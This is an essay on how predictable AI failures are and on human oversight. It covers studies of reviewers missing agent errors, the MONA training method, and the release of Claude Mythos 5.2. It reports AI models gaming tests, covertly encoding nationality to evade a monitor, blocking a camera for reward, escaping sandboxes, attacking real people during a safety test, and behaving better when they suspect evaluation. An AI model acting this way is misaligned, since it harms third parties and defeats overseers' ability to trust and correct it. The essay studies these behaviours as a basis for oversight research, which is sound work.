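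Developers can reduce this harm. Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They then added a penalty for new errors to the training objective, which, up to a point, made updates more compatible without a significant loss of performance.

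Users also have to guess how an AI will do on tasks they have never seen it attempt. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve hard problems may trust it with all three. If the user asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. The first model can do less, but it makes no errors in use because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

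Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tasks to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated whether a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict these revisions and used it to simulate when people would rely on eight real models. GPT-4 scored highest when simulated users relied on any model they thought more likely to be right than wrong, but lowest when mistakes were so serious that users demanded 99% confidence.

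The reversal was small, with scores ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The users were simulated and had seen only one answer, so people with months of experience might judge better. The study still shows that a model's strengths can mislead users about its weaknesses, and users will see more strengths in a more capable model.

### How well people catch failures

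Caseworkers in the benefits example decide the claims themselves. Many organisations instead ask people to review an AI system's output, and reviewers often miss errors.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the programmers had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects when the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

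A detection rate this low would reverse the result in the benefits office. If caseworkers only reviewed the old policy's decisions on self-employed claims and caught 39% of the errors, 218 of the 360 would remain. The 40 errors elsewhere would bring the total to 258, compared with 200 under the new policy. Reviewers would have to catch more than about 56% of the errors on self-employed claims for the old policy to do better. These figures are only illustrative, because reviewing code is different from reviewing claims, and even within the study the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

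Warnings may make reviewers more careful, though perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done one trouble-free task in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer who knows that a group of cases is risky seems to have an advantage over one watching for scattered errors among hundreds of good results.

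Better displays have not stopped people from missing agents' errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the last study, a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

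The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong label suggestions if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Expertise protects people only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

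*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from experiments with artificial checking tasks, so error rates at work may differ. Still, the evidence favours giving people whole cases to decide over asking them to approve an AI's answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared ways of dividing the work between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best one let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people, who saw the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of this division. People made less effort when the AI was confident, and otherwise gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

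Sometimes a person is the worse choice even for a whole case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Handing an average case from that model to a physician would have made the diagnosis worse. A handover could still have helped on a recognisable group of cases where the model did badly and physicians did well, but we can't tell from the averages whether such a group existed.

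A person's failure rate can also change after the handover begins. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI, and that researchers have documented this among endoscopists who used it during colonoscopies. Caseworkers who no longer see ordinary claims might likewise get worse at the difficult ones. If their error rate on self-employed claims rose from 5% to more than 16%, the new policy would become the safer choice even though neither policy had changed.

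## Approving methods or approving results in training and at release

The benefits office had to choose between existing policies. A developer can act earlier, because what it rewards in training affects how well people will understand the resulting policy.

One way to train a system is to reward it for results. A program that learns Go this way is rewarded for winning, so it can learn moves that no expert would play. In 2016 AlphaGo made such a move, known as "Move 37", against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A system trained this way can also find methods that merely exploit the measure of success, as the driving policy did when it went round the end of the stop line.

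*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains why Go is a special case. Its rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the measure of success is flawed, the overseer can't always tell whether a strange strategy with a high score is a real discovery or just exploits a gap in the measure.

The alternative is to reward each step according to whether it looks good before its results are known. A driving instructor, for example, can mark a learner down for entering the oncoming lane without waiting for a crash. A system trained this way mostly learns to do things whose point the overseer can see.

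But giving a reward at every step is not enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for later rewards. If an early step makes a high score possible later, training reinforces that step, even if the overseer disapproved of it.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind that stops later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected value of

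r_i + γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

both taken at step i alone. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

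Suppose a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it writes thorough tests, a rater gives them 0.9 for correctness, and the program earns 0.5 because it fails half of them. If it writes very simple tests, they also earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program earns 1 because it passes them all. Without discounting (γ = 1), ordinary reinforcement learning credits the thorough tests with 1.4 and the simple ones with 1.9, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so training doesn't favour the simple ones, even if nobody notices that they would miss bugs. An overseer who does notice can give thorough tests extra approval.

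### Three tests of the method

Farquhar and colleagues tried this programming task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier steps. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests, and scored well on those but badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agents scored lower in training but higher on the held-back tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

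In the second task, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers set up the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that relied on cash flow would therefore be right on 70% of applications, while one that conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it could be right on all of them.

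The ordinary agents did encode nationality in their summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When only her nationality was changed to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The correct answers were to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities hardly affected their results.

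It is less clear that the monitor taught the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden code. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

In the third task, an agent had to push a block into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera's view and pushing in a second block raised its score if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. A MONA agent never learned to do this, but agents that planned far enough ahead did.

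MONA can also limit how well the agent does this task. The researchers gradually made the approval less accurate and increased the number of steps over which the agent planned. Planning one step at a time was enough when the approval was accurate, but with poor approval the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job at all. Planning too far ahead brought back the cheating. Even with very poor approval, though, they found an intermediate number of steps at which the agent did well and left the camera alone.

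In the other two tasks, MONA gave up only points that an agent could earn by cheating, because the researchers had designed the tasks that way. Those results are good evidence that the method removes an incentive to cheat, but little evidence of how many good strategies it would miss in ordinary work.

### Failures that approval does not prevent

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each expected test and prints the right answer. Flattery by a chatbot is also single-step cheating, because the reward comes at once. The overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how small those steps must be for very capable systems.

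The approval also has to be based on a prediction rather than an observed outcome. When the researchers based it on what happened after a frozen copy of a model finished the loan decision, the cheating came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model picked it up. Using better forecasters could cause a similar problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden code, they would correctly bet that the agent would score well, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the cheating.

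Another criticism is that a system trained to look only one step ahead might still learn to pursue its own goals over many steps. Richard Ngo argued this in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues, who cite him, accept that MONA can't rule it out. MONA removes the training reward for long schemes, but a model may have picked up the tendency to pursue them elsewhere, for example from the character its developers tried to give it.

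### Good strategies that nobody would have approved

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably never have produced Move 37. An overseer who approves only actions that look good will reject some that are good, and in medicine or engineering those could be worth far more than winning a game of Go.

Some of this loss is avoidable, because it is easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. The agent can explain its reasons before the overseer decides, although this also gives it a chance to mislead them. Training doesn't require an instant answer, so the overseer can spend weeks on a judgement or pay a research team to make it.

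In some fields, the loss is avoidable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter if nobody can understand how the models produced it. Rewarding results is the better approach wherever they can be checked this well.

Most work has no such check. Suppose that a share g of the high-scoring strategies nobody understands are really good and bring a benefit G each, while the others each do harm L. Letting the system learn them all is worthwhile if

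g × G > (1 − g) × L

If nine in ten of these strategies are good, the bad ones can be up to nine times as harmful as the good ones are beneficial before the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. But to estimate g, the share that are good, the overseer has to investigate a sample until somebody understands the strategies in it, and an overseer can then approve those strategies. Go players worked out afterwards why Move 37 was good, so they could have approved a similar move the next time. MONA may therefore only delay the use of strategies that people can eventually understand, provided that someone finds them by another route. The objection still fully applies to strategies that no one will ever understand and whose results no one can check.

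In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of the time with MONA, because those systems were weak and did relatively low-stakes work. They recommended closer monitoring first. Eighteen months later, an AI model attacked real people during a safety test. That attack makes it harder to call the stakes low, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

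### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attempted a supply-chain attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

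After incidents of this kind, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty. Anthropic kept that rating when it released Mythos 5.2 in November.

The test results had improved greatly by then. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a test in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The new model was also more capable. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the outside evaluator METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. (Fable is the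 same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.)

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced the suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, reports that in 96% of cases in its own test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

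A model's overall rate of misbehaviour in tests doesn't show how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and misbehaves in 3 of the 100. If all 3 were among the 4 runs in which it suspected nothing, it misbehaved in 75% of the runs it thought were real. If none were, it never misbehaved in those runs, but 4 runs are too few to be reassuring.

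An overseer therefore needs to know whether a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of its behavioural tests, with access to the model's internal activity. The investigator linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

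An outside experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The new model did better in both conditions, so the improvement seems real, but its apparent size doubles from 23 percentage points to 46 with the added line. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and varied the prompt on a single task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and less capable model, describes growing awareness of tests with only modest effects on behaviour.

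Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, since the model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the incidents, two other models did less harm than Mythos 5 and took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The company was therefore similarly wary of drawing conclusions about real use from their behaviour.

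A developer can reduce the uncertainty by running the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested, and publishing the difference. It can also monitor the model after release, usually by having another AI system read its actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are declining, so this safeguard may be getting weaker.

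The case for releasing Mythos 5.2 to replace Mythos 5 is still strong, because a fall from 39% to 3.1% leaves a lot of room for error. In an independent commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low. But the tests are a much weaker guide to how often the new model will misbehave when it believes nobody is testing it.

### Approving future changes in advance

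Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 by about ten weeks, so an approval that covers a single version soon goes out of date. American medical-device law lets regulators approve a limited range of later versions together with the first.

A manufacturer must normally submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

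Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the performance a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The manufacturer cannot release a version that misses the required performance, and it needs a new application for a significant change outside the plan.

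An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the statute existed. The software helps health workers take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and checking whether the picture is good enough for a diagnosis. The FDA later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. A plan for a device like this might allow retraining on images from more patients and require each new version to do at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of scans. It would not let the manufacturer turn the software into a tool for examining the liver.

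This arrangement combines the two kinds of approval. The FDA judges the method of change beforehand, as a MONA overseer judges a step, and test results then determine whether each version may be released. The regulator knows which kinds of change to expect and what standard they must meet, but nobody has to predict exactly what the retrained software will do with a particular patient.

It works best for a device with a narrow purpose, where the manufacturer can say in advance what a good result is. The developer of a general-purpose model could also commit to a training procedure and a set of release tests, but it would struggle to list how the next version might behave differently. If that version could recognise the tests, passing them would also prove less than it does for ultrasound software.

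## Moral arguments for judging by outcomes and for judging by predictability

Now suppose the benefits office has no caseworkers to take over the self-employed claims. It can keep the old policy, which gets 400 claims a year wrong, or switch to the new one, which gets 200 wrong with no pattern anyone can find.

### The outcome view

On the outcome view, an overseer should choose the policy that does less harm in total. Predicting harm matters only if it helps to prevent some. If the office keeps the old policy, about 200 more claimants a year get a wrong decision. Its managers may feel more in control, but a family that can't pay its rent is no better off because somebody expected the mistake. The argument is stronger where failures kill. A regulator might ban a driverless car because its crashes are hard to understand, even though the cars it would replace crash twice as often. It would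 then be letting people die for its own peace of mind. The people who would have lived count as much as anyone else, even though nobody can name them.

The philosopher Alex John London argues along these lines about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set out London's argument to answer it. They quote the conclusion that, unless patients gain something to offset the risk, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Relying on plausible explanations has also hurt patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

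This argument opposes demanding explanations, which is not the same as demanding predictability. Nobody fully knows why lithium works, but doctors know that too much of it in the blood is poisonous, so they test patients' blood and adjust the dose. London also wants hospitals to use opaque systems only for tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate, and developers to look for the conditions in which they become inaccurate. An overseer who did all this would know a good deal about where a system fails.

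Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate program does not necessarily benefit patients. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor responds to it well, and people are more likely to reject a program's good advice when they can't see how it works. Patients gain nothing from a system their doctors refuse to use, even if the doctors are wrong to prefer one they understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simpler models are often as accurate as complex ones on the kind of structured data common in medicine, so choosing a system doctors understand may not mean giving up accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may be a lethal prejudice too.

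These are good reasons to measure what happens to patients and not just how often a program is right. Someone who holds the outcome view can accept all of them. The reasons also matter less at the benefits office, where the policy decides claims itself and no doctor has to be persuaded.

### Bad effects and wrongs

People who object to an unpredictable policy may mean that unpredictability has bad effects, such as users trusting the system in the wrong places or nobody arranging a handover. Evidence can show how large these effects are, and judging a policy by its outcomes already includes them.

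But they may instead mean that the policy wrongs people even if fewer of them are harmed once every effect is included. Counting injuries cannot settle that claim, because it depends on what an overseer owes each person. Philosophers have looked for an argument about this in the fairness of risks, accountability for harm, and consent.

### Whether the office can justify the switch to each person

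The switch cuts errors from 400 to 200 a year, but it also shifts a large amount of risk from self-employed claimants to everyone else. The risk of a wrong decision falls from 36% to 2% for self-employed claimants and rises from 0.44% to 2% for the rest. This prevents about 340 errors a year in the first group and adds about 140 in the second. A claimant with an ordinary job might reasonably ask why her risk should more than quadruple for other people's benefit.

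Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, tries to answer such questions without adding up gains and losses across people. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual, under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, the overseer should choose the option whose strongest individual objection is weakest. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Contractualism favours the rescue because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his, however many millions are watching.

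The switch is easy to justify by this test. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, the switch reduces each self-employed claimant's expected harm by $340 and raises each other claimant's by about $16. The old policy also puts 90% of its errors on a tenth of the claimants. That clustering was useful when caseworkers could step in, but without them it is a reason to drop the policy, because the office would knowingly leave the same group to bear most of the errors every year.

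The test doesn't always give the same answer as the outcome view. Suppose the office had 30,000 other claimants instead of 9,000, with the same error rates. The switch would still prevent 340 errors among the self-employed, but it would add about 467 among the others, so total harm would rise. But each person's gain or loss would be the same as before, so the self-employed would still have the strongest complaint. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes a tension of this kind between two plausible principles, saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

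### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Those calculations discounted each person's harm by how unlikely it was. Contractualists disagree about whether to do this. Ex ante ("beforehand") contractualists judge a choice by the prospects it gives each person when the overseer chooses. Ex post contractualists judge the choice by the losses people can be expected to end up with, and count a foreseeable loss in full even if nobody knows who will suffer it.

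Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging by prospects. In his main example, as Rüger reports it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Judged by losses, the paralysing vaccine is better, because about 1,000 children would die under the other and each would have a stronger complaint than a child who can't use one leg. But someone who cared only about any one of the children would choose the riskier vaccine for that child. Whatever happened, the government could tell each child that it had acted in their interest. Scanlon originally judged by losses but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

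The benefits office can't say the same to its claimants, because the switch worsens the prospects of most of them. Both approaches still favour the switch. If we judge by prospects, the self-employed have far more at stake than the other claimants. If we judge by losses, a wrong decision is equally bad whoever suffers it, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon lets the number of people affected break such ties, which favours the new policy because it makes fewer errors.

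The approaches give different answers in the version with 30,000 other claimants. Prospects still favour the new policy, but losses favour the old one, which would make about 493 errors compared with the new policy's 620. Frick accepts that prospects alone can't decide every case like this. He would spend money on rescuing one trapped miner rather than on cutting 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. But with 1,000 other miners, he thinks the much greater loss of life should also count.

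Rüger argues against Frick with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving each occupant with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to protect that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and everyone's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at it. Judging by prospects then means sacrificing a life only because people can't see whose it is.

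A policy with hidden failures can put an overseer in a similar position. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and a year's claims are already in the queue. The contents of each file then determine whether the policy will decide that claim wrongly. The office may tell every claimant that the risk is 2%, but 200 are certain to get a wrong decision and the rest are certain to get a correct one.

Steuwer argues that the complaints of people in this position count in full. In one of his examples, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this person is, but that person is already certain to die. If a giant roulette wheel picked the victim by real chance, everyone would face only a tiny risk beforehand, and Steuwer would discount the complaint.

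An overseer therefore can't weaken people's complaints by declining to find out who they are, though this doesn't favour the old policy, which also has hidden victims among the self-employed. Frick's view leads to a similar duty to investigate, because he justifies a risky vaccine to each child partly by arguing that there are reasonable limits on what anyone should spend on finding out more. An office that could have found the pattern with a week of cheap testing can't use that justification.

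Judging by prospects also has an odd implication for what the overseer owes people afterwards. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Each person under the flight paths had a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, and $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. Beforehand, paying everyone at risk 50 cents is worth as much to them as promising $500,000 to anyone hit. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he was owed nothing more than his 50 cents. Defenders of the prospects view can reply that others still have a duty to help him. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, the view is still callous, and if it covers the whole loss, judging by losses would permit air travel too. The prospects view would then lose its main advantage,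 that it permits ordinary risky activities.

At the benefits office, paying the 9,000 other claimants about $16 each in advance would cost $140,000, the same as paying $1,000 for each of the 140 extra errors. Paying for the errors is much easier to defend to someone whose claim has gone wrong. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face, which would give the office a reason to reduce the risk and to compensate people for their losses.

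### Whether anyone is answerable

Another argument is that unpredictable systems do harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict, even in principle, what those machines will do, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

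The argument is much weaker when the kind of failure is predictable. The office can't predict which claims the new policy will get wrong, but it knew from testing to expect about 200 errors a year. By using the policy, its managers choose to accept those errors, much as a hospital is responsible for the known complication rate of an operation it offers. Some philosophers even think the problem with AI is that too many people are responsible, because so many train, test, buy and run each system.

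Blame is harder to assign for an emergent failure of a kind nobody had imagined. The overseer chose a system that could surprise people, but anyone who introduces a new product does the same, and that alone seems too little to justify blame. One response is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens would have a military commander accept blame and punishment for any harm done by autonomous weapons under the commander's control. A milder proposal is that people can make themselves answerable for such harm without having to accept punishment for what they could not have foreseen.

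Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the benefits office, someone can take on the duty to prevent further errors and explain to the public why the office uses the policy, but there may be nobody who deserves blame for a particular wrong decision, or who can tell the claimant why it happened. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a different gap, which arises because promises and statements create commitments to the person who hears them. If a chatbot promises payment by Friday, the claimant needs somebody to be bound by that promise. The office could agree in advance to honour whatever its chatbot promises, but it would then be committed to promises it can't foresee.

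Even if some gap remains, it is a poor reason to keep the old policy. Under that policy, the managers are clearly responsible for the 360 errors on self-employed claims, because they knew about the problem and carried on. But most of those claimants would surely prefer a correct decision to having someone to blame.

### Consent and planning

Predictability helps the people at risk protect themselves, so it does more than make overseers comfortable. A passenger who knows that a driverless taxi is dangerous at night can take the bus after dark. If nobody can predict when its replacement will fail, she can protect herself only by never using it.

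*Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (Voorhoeve, 2007) adapts an example from Scanlon that shows why this may matter morally. Officials have to move hazardous material through a town, and people will be safe if they stay indoors. A standard warning would reach everyone, but one person, Curious, would go to look anyway and suffer permanent lung damage. A more vivid warning would persuade everyone who received it, but it would cost more and miss one person, Walker, who would go out unaware and suffer the same harm. Voorhoeve thinks most people would prioritise protecting Walker, because Curious could have avoided the harm by choosing differently.

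People who know about a policy's failures and can avoid them are in a position like Curious's, while people subject to an unpredictable policy are in one like Walker's. Voorhoeve rejects the view that people lose all grounds for complaint once they knowingly take a risk, because that view gives too little weight to protecting them from unwise choices. So on his view, a warning doesn't necessarily end the overseer's duty. A taxi company that knows tired passengers will ignore its notice about night driving has to do more than post it.

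Patients can consent to an operation with a 2% complication rate without anyone knowing whether they will be among the 2%. They do need to know what may go wrong, how often, and what the alternatives are. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI is more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to follow it, even though they often won't be able to understand how it reached its conclusions. That opacity may make it harder for a doctor to discuss the choice with a patient, because the doctor could tell her how often the system is right but not why it recommends this treatment for her.

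Many people affected by AI never get to consent to it. A pedestrian doesn't choose which cars use the road, and someone who needs benefits can't take the claim to another office. They may still need to plan. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that law must be able to guide people's conduct. A claimant deciding whether to sign a lease needs some idea of how the office will apply the benefit rules to her. The new policy makes planning easier for a self-employed claimant, because her chance of a correct decision is 98% rather than 64%.

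The most convincing case of someone being wronged even though overall outcomes improve is that of a person who could once avoid the danger and no longer can. Suppose a passenger avoids it by taking a taxi only by day. The company then replaces the driving system, which halves injuries overall but raises her risk. If the company doesn't tell her, she has a serious complaint whatever the totals are, because she still relies on a precaution that no longer works. If it does tell her, and she has another way to travel, it is harder to say how the company has wronged her. The wrong therefore seems to come from concealing the change or leaving her no alternative, rather than from unpredictability itself.

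### Whether good judgement can be predictable

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that demanding narrow predictability of AI systems makes their decisions worse in morally difficult situations, because they lose the flexibility to handle conflicting values and details that no simple rule covers. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism, according to which a reason for an act in one case may be a reason against it in another. Brophy instead proposes "broad predictability", which allows a system's answers to vary as long as they are consistent with widely accepted moral principles.

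A good caseworker might accept a late claim because the claimant had been in hospital. A rule listing every acceptable excuse would make decisions easier to predict but would treat some people badly. People can trust the caseworker without predicting each of her decisions, but they need to know that she will take serious illness into account and won't, say, refuse a claim because she dislikes the claimant's surname.

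Brophy also treats some of the variation in language models' answers as a sign of sensitivity to context, but that can't explain variation when the context is the same. If a policy accepts a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday under the same rules, the second claimant was refused through bad luck rather than for any subtle moral reason.

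## Foreseeability in negligence: how precisely must the harm be foreseen

A court has to decide whether an injured person gets compensation, even if people still disagree about whether an unpredictable policy wrongs anyone. If the successor taxi hurts a passenger at noon, she will probably sue the company for negligence, and the company will answer that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Nobody could have known that this car would hit a parked lorry on this street, but the company could have known that the car would sometimes hit things. The result may depend on how much detail the court expects the company to have foreseen.

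### Duty, breach and consequences

Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence claim. The court first asks whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, which often depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk to someone in the injured person's position. It then asks whether the defendant breached that duty by taking too little care against foreseeable risks. Finally, it asks whether the injury was close enough to those risks for the defendant to have to pay for it. American lawyers call this last limit proximate cause, and English lawyers call it remoteness.

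In the United States a judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the other two questions. A judge who finds no duty can end the claim before any jury hears it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that most state courts still consider foreseeability at the duty stage, though they disagree about what the defendant must have foreseen. Some ask about the particular injury and others about a general class of risk. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from this stage, partly because it depends on facts that a jury should weigh.

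At the breach stage, foreseeability is a matter of degree. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. Both were equally careless, because both created the same range of dangers.

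Courts look more closely at the actual injury when they consider proximate cause. A claim can fail at this stage because the injury was of an unforeseeable type, came about through an unexpected chain of events, or happened to someone outside the area of foreseeable danger.

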